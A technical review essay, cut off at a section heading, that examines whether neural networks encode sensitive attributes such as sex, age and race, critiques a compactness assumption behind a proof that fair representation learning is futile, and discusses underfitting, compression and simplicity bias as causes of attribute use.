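The ideal test would change only the attribute features of an image and compare the predictions. This is easy when researchers design the images. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits on a red or blue background in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. In one version of the data, half of the even digits and half of the odd ones were on blue, so color did not help to distinguish them.

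A probe predicted the background color with 91% accuracy from a plain fully connected network, but with only 56% accuracy from a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image. Guessing would give 50%. Neither network had a fairness constraint, and both classified about 95% of the digits correctly. The share of digits classified as even differed between red and blue backgrounds by only 2 percentage points for the fully connected network and 1 point for the convolutional one.

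The fully connected network therefore encoded color but hardly used it, at least on average. Reddy and colleagues compared groups of images rather than recoloring individual ones, so effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The convolutional result is some of the best evidence here that ordinary training can produce a network that barely encodes an easily visible attribute.

Medical researchers can't edit a patient's sex in an X-ray, so they usually edit the network's representation of the X-ray instead. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took representations of 230,697 X-rays from six pretrained networks. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they used a linear formula to predict the representation from the characteristic, then subtracted that prediction. They then retrained a linear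 classifier for each of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and measured how far its AUC fell.

A probe predicted sex with an average AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. For race, the probe's AUC was 0.83 and the drop was 0.0015. The probe predicted heart failure less well, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The drop depended much more on how strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding than on how well the network encoded it.

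This measures only linear use. After the removal, a neural probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97, although a nonlinear removal method ranked the five characteristics Kim and colleagues tried in the same order. They also retrained the classifier each time, so the experiment shows how much a new classifier depends on the information, which may differ from how much the original one used it.

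In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a network encodes age to see whether its fairness changed. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and added a second output that predicted age. They scaled that output's training signal up or down, or reversed it, to make each network encode age more or less strongly. In total they trained 125 networks, with five random starts for each of 25 settings. They measured unfairness by how much a network's error rates changed with the patient's age.

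In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without it. Networks that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between encoding and unfairness. Brown and colleagues then removed some training images to widen the age difference to about 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they instead matched the ages of the two groups, they found no significant correlation.

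They also compared networks that encoded age about equally strongly, with an average probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on the age-matched data, and by about 47% per decade in those trained on the data with the wide age gap. Probe error alone would not have distinguished these networks. Age was closest to being an uninformative attribute in the age-matched data, where even strong encoding of it did no measurable harm to fairness.

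Encoding and unfairness can also occur together without one causing the other. A network for skin conditions strongly encoded age and detected acne less well in older patients, but varying how strongly age was encoded had no significant effect on fairness (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the disease looking different in some groups and poorer labels. For enlarged hearts in CheXpert, however, stronger encoding of race was associated with less fairness. Their method compares many networks from one training setup, so it cannot show whether a particular network uses age for a particular patient. It could also miss a use of age that leaves the measured error rates unchanged.

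*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models, too, can encode linguistic properties that their main task does not require.

Strong encoding does not necessarily expose patients to privacy attacks either. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) studied attacks that try to work out whether a patient's scans were in a model's training data, using small classifiers trained on representations from three pretrained networks. On CheXpert, how strongly a representation encoded a patient's sex, race or age did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to these attacks. All 72 associations tested were statistically equivalent to zero, though this finding does not address fairness.

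When they erased the linear information about sex, race and age and retrained the classifiers, the attacks worked as well as before, but one fairness gap in diagnosis shrank. With one network, classifiers had wrongly called patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than patients in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points. With another network, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. These classifiers probably did use some of the age information in the representations. But age is related to disease in CheXpert, so it could help prediction in a way that an uninformative attribute could not.

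## The compactness assumption and the proof that rests on it

Several of the networks described so far encoded sex, race or color even though this did not help prediction. Jones and colleagues (2025) prove that a properly trained model encodes no sensitive information when its training data are unbiased, but the proof rests on an assumption about what training does, and those networks appear to violate it.

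Jones and colleagues also use the assumption to argue that fair representation learning (FRL) is futile under IID evaluation, which means testing a model on data from the same distribution as its training data.

### The assumption in symbols

Let X be the whole input and X* some part of it. Jones and colleagues write R = f_θ(X*) to mean that the representation changes only when X* changes. The rest of the input is X \ X*. Their Assumption 4.1, the compactness assumption, is

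R_ERM = f_θ(X*) ⟺ Y ⊥ (X \ X*) | X*

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and ⟺ means "if and only if". In words, the representation of a model trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) depends on a set of features exactly when the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction once those features are known. Such a set is called a *Markov blanket* of the label. In unbiased skin images, the lesion's pixels are a Markov blanket, so the representation should depend on them and ignore skin tone.

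Taken literally, the formula doesn't exclude skin tone. The whole image is also a Markov blanket, because it leaves out nothing that could add information. The representation would then have to depend on the lesion alone and also on everything in the image. Requiring the features to be *sufficient* for the prediction therefore rules nothing out. *Minimality* excludes skin tone by requiring the representation to use the smallest sufficient set of features. Some textbooks make this part of the definition of a Markov blanket. Jones and colleagues clearly intend it, since they relate their assumption to a principle that representations should be both minimal and sufficient.

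There may also be more than one smallest set. Suppose every patient with a malignant lesion in the training data is over 60, every patient with a benign one is younger, and the lesion pixels are also enough to determine the diagnosis. The data count as unbiased because age adds nothing once the lesion is known. But the lesion also adds nothing once age is known, so a model that uses only age satisfies the assumption just as well as one that uses only the lesion.

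### From the assumption to futility

Jones and colleagues begin with fair representations, which are independent of the sensitive attribute. In Lemma 4.2, they claim that these can depend only on the task features X_Z. They reason that a representation that depended on the attribute features X_A would reveal the attribute, because X_A is related to it by definition. This step doesn't use the compactness assumption.

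Lemma 4.3 concerns ordinary training, and does use it:

R_ERM ⊥ A ⟺ Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z

The right-hand side defines unbiased data, for which the task features alone are sufficient. The compactness assumption then implies that the ERM representation depends only on those features, and Jones and colleagues conclude that it is independent of the attribute. On biased data the model also needs the attribute features, so its representation encodes the attribute.

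FRL is *effective* only if it removes information that ERM would have encoded. By Lemma 4.3, ERM encodes the attribute only when the training data are biased, so FRL can be effective only when the training data are biased. This is Lemma 4.6, and it needs the compactness assumption because Lemma 4.3 does.

Next comes the cost of removing information. Jones and colleagues call a fair representation *harmless* if, on the test data, it contains as much information about the label as the whole input does:

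I(Y; R_FRL) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)

The right-hand side is the sum of I(Y; X_Z), the information the task features carry about the label, and I(Y; X_A | X_Z), the information the attribute features add. By Lemma 4.2, the fair representation depends only on the task features, and no computation on those features can create new information about the label, so the left-hand side is at most I(Y; X_Z). The two sides can be equal only if the attribute features add nothing, so harmlessness implies unbiased test data (Lemma 4.7). This lemma doesn't need the compactness assumption because it doesn't involve ERM.

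The futility result, Proposition 4.8, now follows in one line. Effective FRL requires biased training data and harmless FRL requires unbiased test data, so FRL can't be both effective and harmless if the training and test distributions are the same. It discards useful information when the data is biased and has nothing to remove when the data is unbiased. Only the claim about unbiased data depends on the compactness assumption.

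### When task features reveal the attribute

The proof of Lemma 4.3 includes the step that if the representation depends only on task features, it is independent of the attribute. This step is valid only if the task features are themselves independent of the attribute. They are independent in the causal diagram that Jones and colleagues draw for unbiased data, because nothing connects the attribute to the disease or its signs. But the definition of unbiased data doesn't require this independence.

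The first of the two invented skin clinics shows the difference. Age was redundant there, so the data were unbiased, but older patients had irregular borders more often. A representation that records only the border is as compact as the assumption requires, yet it still contains 0.19 bits of information about age group. Lemmas 4.3 and 4.6 both fail at this clinic. FRL could be effective because there is information about age to remove, even though the data are unbiased.

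Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, describe how the same thing happens when a disease looks alike in two groups but is more common in one. If π_a is the disease rate in group a, the distribution of the representation in that group is a mixture:

p(r | a) = π_a · p(r | ill) + (1 − π_a) · p(r | healthy)

Even if ill patients have the same representations in both groups, and healthy patients do too, the overall mix of representations differs between the groups because their illness rates differ. At the second skin clinic, for example, malignant lesions look the same at any age, as do benign ones, but older patients have more malignant lesions. As a result, 45% of older patients have lesions with irregular borders, compared with 35% of younger patients. Parikh and colleagues conclude that a model can encode only task-specific features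 and still reveal a patient's group.

FRL is still futile at the first clinic, for a reason that doesn't involve the compactness assumption. If a representation keeps everything the image shows about a patient's risk, each patient's risk can be calculated from it. If the representation is also independent of age, these risks must have the same distribution among older and younger patients, and so the same average. But the average risk in a group is its disease rate, and the rates are 40% and 20%. So no representation can be independent of age and keep all the information about risk. The same is true whenever disease rates differ between groups and the image accounts for the difference.

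The border carries 0.15 bits of information about malignancy. A representation computed from the border alone can be independent of age only if it treats irregular and regular borders alike, and it then loses all of this information.

### How large the loss must be

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors that result. If a representation is independent of the attribute, any classifier that sees only the representation must give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups. This property is called *demographic parity*. Let e₀ and e₁ be the classifier's error rates in the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ the true rates of the condition. Then

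e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The proof adds up the errors a classifier must make if it labels the same share of two groups malignant. Suppose 40% of older patients and 20% of younger patients have malignant lesions, and the classifier labels 30% of each group malignant. It must miss malignant lesions in at least 10% of older patients and wrongly label at least 10% of younger patients malignant. A different common rate q can move errors from one group to the other, but the two error rates always add up to at least 20 points, because the distances from q to 40% and from q to 20% do.

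At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more. Zhao and Gordon also point out that the limit weights both groups equally, whatever their size. A classifier can have a low overall error rate while nearly all of its errors fall on a small minority.

The limit matters most when the task features are very informative. If the border fully determined the diagnosis, an ordinary classifier would make no mistakes, and demographic parity would raise the sum of the two groups' error rates to at least 20 points. But at the first clinic the border is a weak sign, since even an irregular one means only a 50% risk. A classifier that calls every lesion benign is already as accurate as any other there. Its error rates of 40% and 20% add up to 60 points, so the limit of 20 has no effect. FRL still destroys information at this clinic, which makes the estimated risks worse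 but does not add wrong yes-or-no answers.

Some FRL methods avoid this limit by removing the attribute only among patients with the same label. Ill patients in the two groups must then have the same distribution of representations, and so must healthy patients, but the groups' overall distributions may differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when base rates differ, removing group information both within each label and overall leaves no predictive signal. This follows from Parikh and colleagues' mixture formula. If p(r | ill) and p(r | healthy) are the same in both groups, the groups' overall distributions are mixtures of the two in different proportions, and these mixtures can be equal only if p(r | ill) = p(r | healthy).

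### An exception when disease rates are equal

This obstacle disappears when disease rates are equal, but that case also reveals a gap in Lemma 4.2. Suppose healthy hearts are on average 13 cm wide in men and 12 cm in women, and the heart-enlarging disease from the earlier example, which is equally common in both sexes, adds 2 cm in either sex. The data are biased because knowing the patient's sex helps a model interpret the width.

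Consider a representation with only one number, the patient's heart width minus the healthy average for their sex. A man with a 15 cm heart and a woman with a 14 cm heart both get a 2. If individual variation is the same in both sexes, this number has the same distribution for men and women, so it doesn't encode sex. It also keeps everything the image shows about the disease. But the network has to detect sex to compute this number, so the number depends on the attribute features, which Lemma 4.2 rules out.

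An ordinary network might instead store heart width and sex as separate numbers and combine them only in its last layer, so its representation would encode sex. FRL could then remove sex from the representation by moving the correction to an earlier layer, without losing any information about the disease. FRL would then be effective and harmless on identically distributed data, contrary to Proposition 4.8. Existing FRL methods may or may not find this solution.

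The table applies these results to the examples used so far.

| Example | Disease rates | Does ERM encode the attribute? | Can a representation independent of the attribute keep all the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex in the opening X-ray case (independent) | Equal | Not if the compactness assumption holds | Yes |
| Age at the first skin clinic (redundant) | Different | Yes, even if the assumption holds | No |
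| Age at the second skin clinic (useful) | Different | Yes | No |
| Sex in the heart example (useful) | Equal | It can | Yes |

Where disease rates differ, FRL causes harm regardless of what ERM encodes. In the opening X-ray case, FRL could remove sex without harm, and the only reason to call it futile is the compactness assumption, which implies that ERM already leaves sex out.

### Why training might produce minimal representations

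Since ERM contains no penalty for keeping extra information, minimality would have to come from somewhere else. Jones and colleagues refer to the *information bottleneck*, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. It defines the best representation as the one that minimizes

I(X; R) − β · I(R; Y)

The first term is the amount of information the representation keeps about the input. The second is the amount it has about the label, where more is better. The number β sets how many bits of input information are worth keeping for one more bit about the label. ERM maximizes something like the second term without penalizing the first.

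Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, connected this principle to irrelevant attributes. They call a variable N a *nuisance* if it affects the input but is independent of the label, and prove that for a sufficient representation

I(R; N) ≤ I(R; X) − I(X; Y)

The right-hand side is the information the representation holds beyond what the label requires. If this excess is zero, the representation cannot encode any nuisance. But a patient's sex is one bit of information when men and women are equally common, so a representation with one excess bit can encode it fully. The limit therefore restricts how much representations can encode about sex only when they are very close to minimal.

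Sex in the opening example is a nuisance in this sense, but age at the first skin clinic isn't, because it correlates with the label. The theorem therefore doesn't cover redundant attributes such as age.

To argue that training produces minimal representations, Achille and Soatto treat the network's weights as noisy. Noisy weights can't store much about the training data, and they show that this limits how much information the representation can carry about each input. Standard training uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples, and in their view this randomness has a similar effect.

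Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported observing compression directly. They trained 50 small networks from different random starting points on an artificial yes-or-no task with 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible input patterns. To measure information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals and recorded which input patterns fell into the same intervals. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the following thousands.

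Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the loss of information to randomness in training. Once a network fits its data, the average adjustment to its weights is close to zero, and most of each adjustment comes from random differences between batches. The weights then drift randomly among the many solutions that fit the data, which erases details of the input that the network doesn't need.

If all networks trained this way, the compactness assumption would reasonably describe a model after long training. But when they trained networks on only 5% of the patterns, the later phase also removed information about the label. With too little data, compression did not reliably separate relevant information from irrelevant information.

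### The objections to compression

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment, changing only the neurons' function from tanh to ReLU. Tanh squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU, which most modern networks use, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, information about the input kept rising and there was no compression phase.

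They explain the difference with a model of three neurons. As training increases the weights, a tanh neuron's outputs move towards −1 and 1. Most then land in the two end intervals, so the measured information drops towards one bit. A ReLU neuron's positive outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading out.

They also trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes randomness from the adjustments. The tanh networks compressed just as much as before, so random wandering can't be the main cause of their compression. Compression also didn't track performance on new data, since some networks generalized well without compressing and others compressed while overfitting.

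In another experiment, closer to the question about sensitive attributes, they gave a network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the correct answer and 70 were noise. The network's total information about the input did not fall during training. But its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then declined, while it was still learning from the relevant ones.

This supports a weaker version of the compactness assumption, in which training reduces irrelevant information but may not eliminate it. It also suggests that a network stopped near the peak would retain more of that information than a fully trained one. However, the network was linear, and the irrelevant inputs were separate from the relevant ones, which is not the case for sex and disease in an X-ray. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites 2019 work by Gabrié and colleagues that extends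 the finding to ReLU networks, which can compress if the task includes irrelevant information.

Researchers still disagree about how generally compression occurs. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence for a separate compression phase inconclusive and many earlier measurements unreliable, because the results depend heavily on how information is estimated.

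### Why a deterministic network may discard almost nothing

Part of the difficulty is that a trained classifier normally contains no randomness, so the same image always produces the same internal numbers. If two different images always produce different numbers, then anyone who knew the network could in principle recover the image from the numbers, and the representation would contain all the information in the image.

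*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is the normal situation for networks with tanh neurons. If the inputs are a finite set, the information a layer holds about them is the same constant for almost every choice of weights. For the 4,096 patterns, it is 12 bits both before and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is infinite. The information can't fall in either case, so the earlier experiments must have measured something else.

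Goldfeld and colleagues also tested a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, about the crudest measurement possible. Almost every one of 10,000 images still produced a unique pattern in every layer throughout training.

A ReLU neuron turns every negative value into zero, so its output entirely loses the differences between those values. Other neurons in the layer may preserve this information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the components of a language model, which aren't invertible for arbitrary inputs, and the whole model, which can be treated as invertible for inputs of practical interest.

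An invented example shows what this means for a sensitive attribute. Suppose a representation is the single number

r = t + a/1000

where t measures signs of disease in steps of 0.1, and a is +1 for men and −1 for women. Anyone who can read the third decimal place knows the patient's sex with certainty, so by the strict definition this representation encodes sex completely. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The signs of disease remain easy to read, but the AUC for predicting sex falls from 1.0 to about 0.56.

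Jones and colleagues use the strict definition. Lemma 4.3 holds only if the mutual information between the attribute and the ERM representation is exactly zero, so even a value of 0.001 violates it. Training starts from random weights and stops after a limited number of steps, so it would rarely remove all information about an attribute as visible as sex in an X-ray.

A more realistic version of the assumption is that irrelevant differences become small compared with relevant ones. Goldfeld and colleagues found evidence for this. They argue that the earlier experiments had measured *clustering*, in which inputs with the same label move closer together inside the network. Later work on neural collapse describes an extreme form of it. As the clusters tighten, differences between men and women with the same diagnosis become harder to detect when there is noise.

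Clustering isn't guaranteed either. In the digit network, it appeared in the last two layers but hardly at all in the first two. A small tanh network reached 98% test accuracy with a constraint on its weights that prevented tight clusters, compared with 97% without the constraint. Good predictions therefore don't require a compact representation, even in this looser sense.

The digit networks that Reddy and colleagues trained also give mixed evidence for the compactness assumption. It was nearly true of the convolutional network, which barely encoded the irrelevant background color, but clearly false of the fully connected network, although both had learned the same task about equally well.

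### What remains of the proof without the assumption

If the compactness assumption fails, Lemma 4.3 no longer holds, and so neither does Lemma 4.6. An ERM model trained on unbiased data may then encode the attribute. Removing it would count as effective, and in the opening X-ray case it would also be harmless, because a representation can leave out sex and keep everything about the disease. Nothing in the proof rules out FRL being both effective and harmless. Lemma 4.7 doesn't rule it out either, since it concerns only biased test data.

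Jones and colleagues concede in their appendix that FRL might help when the compactness assumption fails. But that failure implies only that the representation may depend on the attribute features. If the last layer cancels that information, removing it won't change any prediction.

Even under the assumption, the futility result doesn't directly compare the accuracy of FRL and ERM. A representation is harmless only if it keeps all the label information in the input, and a network trained on limited data may not do that, with or without FRL. Suppose an image contains 0.50 bits of information about a disease, an ERM representation keeps 0.40 and an FRL representation keeps 0.45. The FRL representation isn't harmless by this definition, but it is better than the ERM one. Jones and colleagues describe their assumption as an idealisation based on unlimited data, so it can't rule out such a case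 when training stops early or the sample is small.

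## How underfitting can make a model use an uninformative attribute

A model with two inputs can show how underfitting could cause the reliance on sensitive attributes that Jones and colleagues suspect. A model can underfit because training stopped too early, because a penalty kept its weights small, or because it is too simple to represent the true relation. Each of these can make a model use a redundant attribute, such as age at the first skin clinic, but is much less likely to make it use an independent attribute, such as sex in the opening X-ray example.

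### An example with two features

Suppose the label equals a task feature x₁. A second feature, x₂, reveals the sensitive attribute and has correlation r = 0.5 with x₁. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. Because x₁ alone determines the label, x₂ is redundant, and the correct weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

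*Ridge regression* minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂²). Its solution is

w₁ = (1 + λ − r²) / ((1 + λ)² − r²)
w₂ = λr / ((1 + λ)² − r²)

Gradient descent has no penalty. It starts here with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If the steps are very small, the weights at time t are

w₁ = 1 − ½[exp(−(1 − r)t) + exp(−(1 + r)t)]
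w₂ = ½[exp(−(1 − r)t) − exp(−(1 + r)t)]

| Training | w₁ (task feature) | w₂ (attribute) |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.052 |
| No penalty, trained to the end | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent, t = 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Gradient descent, t = 1 | 0.585 | 0.192 |
| Gradient descent, t = 3 | 0.883 | 0.106 |
| Gradient descent, t = 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

At t = 1 the model uses the attribute. If two patients have the same x₁ but their x₂ values differ by 2, their predictions differ by 0.38.

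The attribute's weight, w₂, rises until just after t = 1 and then falls back towards zero. At the start the model predicts 0 for everyone, so its error equals the label. Because x₂ correlates with the label, raising w₂ reduces the error, though only half as fast as raising w₁. Once w₁ is close to 1, little error remains, and w₂ has to shrink for the predictions to become exact. The ridge penalty has a similar effect because it is smaller when the weight is spread over correlated features. Two weights of ½ incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1.

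Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that if λ = 1/t, the expected squared error in the weights from gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that from ridge regression. Both methods learn most slowly along directions in which the data vary little. In the example, the label is x₁, which equals half of x₁ + x₂ plus half of x₁ − x₂. Because the features are correlated, their sum varies more than their difference. By t = 1, gradient descent has learned 78% of the part that depends on the sum but only 39% of the part that depends on the difference, so the model still gives x₂ some weight.

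If r = 0, both formulas give w₂ = 0 for every penalty and every stopping time. The model's error never correlates with x₂, so nothing moves w₂ away from zero. In this population model, underfitting therefore gives weight to a redundant attribute but not to an independent one.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a more general version with many features and noisy labels. Without a penalty, the model's expected reliance on the redundant features is zero, and with a penalty it generally isn't. They also show that at the penalty with the lowest test loss, a stronger penalty would still increase this reliance. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy alone would therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the redundant features.

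They measure reliance by giving the model one person's attribute features with another person's task features and testing whether the prediction still varies with the first person's label. This measure is always zero for an attribute that is independent of the label, even if the model uses the attribute, so it can't detect such use.

### When the model is too simple

More training won't help a model that can't represent the task feature. If the model in the example could use only x₂, its best weight would be 0.5, which is higher than any value of w₂ in the table.

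In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) studied this kind of underfitting in decisions such as hiring and college admissions. In their model, an applicant's true value depends on certain features and not on group membership, but fewer members of a disadvantaged group have the features that produce high values. A simple score ignores some features and gives all applicants who share the remaining ones their average value. They prove that if those applicants differ in true value, adding group membership to the score makes selection more accurate but leaves the disadvantaged group worse off.

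Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose, among applicants with the same grades, 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group write strong essays. Group membership now helps predict the quality of the unread essay, and a college that uses it will mark down disadvantaged applicants who write well. If the share were 45% in both groups, group membership would still be useless for prediction after the college stopped reading essays.

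A network that is too small to detect a subtle sign of disease, but can easily detect age, would be in the same position as this college. Khani and Liang found the same effect for missing features, whereas here the information is in the input and the model fails to extract it.

### What was there before training

The result for independent attributes depends on starting with weights of zero. Real networks start with random weights or with weights from earlier training on another task. Suppose r = 0 but w₂ starts at 0.3. It then shrinks as 0.3·exp(−t), to 0.11 at t = 1 and almost zero at t = 10. If training stops early, the model may therefore use an independent attribute because training hasn't finished removing the initial weight. With random starting weights, this use is as likely to favor one group as the other.

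A network can encode an attribute for much longer than it uses it. Suppose earlier training has given a network two internal numbers, one equal to x₁ and one equal to x₂, and its new last layer starts with weights of zero. If x₂ is independent, its weight in the last layer stays at zero. The second internal number then has no effect on the prediction, so training doesn't change it. A probe could recover the attribute perfectly however long training lasted, even though the model would never use it. A weight penalty would gradually shrink the number without removing it entirely.

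This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training only partly suppresses irrelevant features. They trained their image networks for 90 epochs, so very short training can't be the whole explanation. They also found that a trained network's representations resembled those of an untrained network more than those of a network trained on a different task.

Many medical classifiers don't change the starting representation. Askari and Golnari, for example, froze their pretrained networks, so sex, age and race were exactly as easy to recover from the representations after training as before.

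Parikh and colleagues found that networks they trained on CheXpert with standard training encoded more about sex than diagnosis required. Probes predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98. A method that aligned the representations of men and women with the same diagnosis lowered the AUC for sex to about 0.6, while the AUC for the disease fell by only 0.01. The result doesn't show whether training added the unnecessary information or failed to remove it.

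### Why easy features come first

In the two-feature example, the attribute's weight starts out growing at half the speed of the task feature's. It can grow faster if the attribute is more prominent in the input. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this. Let β_c be the strength of the task feature, β_s the strength of the attribute, and α the probability that the attribute matches the label when both take two values. The model learns the attribute faster early in training if

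β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Suppose the attribute is three times as strong as the task feature. If it matches the label 80% of the time, the left side is 1.8 times β_c, and the model learns the attribute first. If it matches 60% of the time, the left side is only 0.6 times β_c. If the two are uncorrelated, α is ½ and the left side is zero, no matter how strong the attribute is. In experiments with a linear model on artificial data, the loss on examples where attribute and label disagree changed as this condition predicts.

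Networks also learn a feature earlier when it is easy to compute. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. A third, redundant input matches the label most of the time. They prove that a two-layer network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast, which slows its learning of the true rule.

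In their main theorem, the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and 0% on the exceptions. Without the third input, about the same amount of training would have been enough to learn the true rule. They also have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network learns the true rule later but also keeps the shortcut, unlike the linear model above.

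Hermann and Lampinen found that their networks relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a difficult one that matched it 90% of the time. Probes could also recover the easy features best from the untrained network, so what a network encodes before training may help predict what it will use. However, neither feature determined the label, so the easy one still added some information.

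Position papers and theory generally describe the same order of learning. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) summarizes work in which networks learned differences between the classes' averages before more complex statistics. It also offers another explanation, that networks may learn frequent patterns first and that these tend to be simple.

The order in which a model learns features depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, which learns the dominant feature first, with the Muon optimizer, which learns features more evenly. The task was to recognize handwritten digits in images where an added pixel served as a shortcut. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

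Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for easy features as a trade-off between the number of bits needed to describe a model and the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.2 extra bits per example to correct, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and no extra bits per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total until there are 4,500 examples. In tests with colored digits, networks switched between features as the dataset grew, roughly as the theory predicts. According to this theory, a model would never use an independent attribute, because describing it takes bits and doesn't reduce the number needed to correct errors at any dataset size.

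### How group bias changes during training

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives how a linear classifier changes throughout training on data from two groups. In one case, the same rule determines the label in both groups, but one group has more positive labels. Group membership is therefore redundant, even though it predicts the label correctly for 90% of examples.

The classifier first aligned almost perfectly with the difference between the groups, then turned away from it and learned the true rule. With the paper's settings, its formulas imply that the classifier learned the group difference about 160 times faster than the rule. The attribute's weight in the two-feature example rises and falls in the same way, but the early phase is much more extreme here because the groups are far apart in the input.

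In other cases, Jain and colleagues gave the two groups slightly different rules, which made group membership informative, and measured which group had the larger error. That group could change twice during training. The classifier first did better on the group that was larger and had more uneven labels, then on the group whose data varied more, and finally on the group with the better combination of size and variation. They saw similar reversals in small networks trained on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. An audit partway through training can therefore misidentify the group that the finished model will disadvantage.

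Stopping early can also reduce bias. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tracked how the language model Pythia-6.9b learned to link occupations with gender. As training went on, the model became better at predicting "male" than "female", and more confident in doing so. Stopping earlier would have improved their fairness measure by 92.5% and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%. Gender probably helps predict words in ordinary text, so longer training would strengthen the association instead of removing it.

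Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, likewise find there may be a best penalty or training time. They compare the gap between two groups' errors under a shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. A shared model can widen this gap even without a misleading correlation, so their results are more about unequal accuracy than about use of an attribute.

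### Underestimation

*Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) examines a different effect of underfitting, called *underestimation*, in which a classifier predicts an outcome less often than it occurs. In Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A model with five decision trees predicted that 6% of the women did. A model with 50 trees came closer to 11%, though its overall accuracy was only slightly higher (86% instead of 85%).

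Underestimation can affect one group more than another even if the model doesn't use group membership. Suppose a well-fitted model uses people's jobs to estimate that some men have an 80% chance of a high salary and some women have a 70% chance. An underfit model moves every estimate halfway towards the overall high-salary rate of 24%, which gives 52% for these men and 47% for these women. With a cutoff of 50%, it predicts high salaries for all of these men and none of these women.

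For a more controlled test, Cunningham and Delany added an artificial sensitive attribute to two small datasets and trained neural networks with different weight penalties. In the control condition, the sensitive group made up 30% of both classes. Strong penalties made the networks severely underestimate the rarer, desirable class, but by about the same amount for the sensitive group as for everyone. This agrees with the two-feature example, in which underfitting makes predictions worse but does not make the model use an independent attribute.

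In the other condition, the sensitive group made up only 15% of the desirable class and 30% of the other class. Strong penalties now caused more underestimation for that group than overall. But this attribute's values depended directly on the label, so it added information unless the other features already determined the class. A follow-up, *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (Blanzeisky and Cunningham, 2021), found that weight penalties, rare outcomes and small groups each affect underestimation.

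The control condition is the closest test here of an independent attribute in an underfit network, but it had too little data to reveal a small difference. The two datasets have 403 and 440 examples, and each test set contained only about 20 members of the sensitive group in the desirable class.

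## Small datasets and chance correlations

Besides underfitting, Jones and colleagues say that too little training data might lead a model to rely on useless sensitive information. Underfitting mainly gives weight to redundant attributes, but a small sample can also give weight to an attribute that is independent in the population, because such an attribute almost always has some chance correlation in a sample.

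### How large chance gaps are

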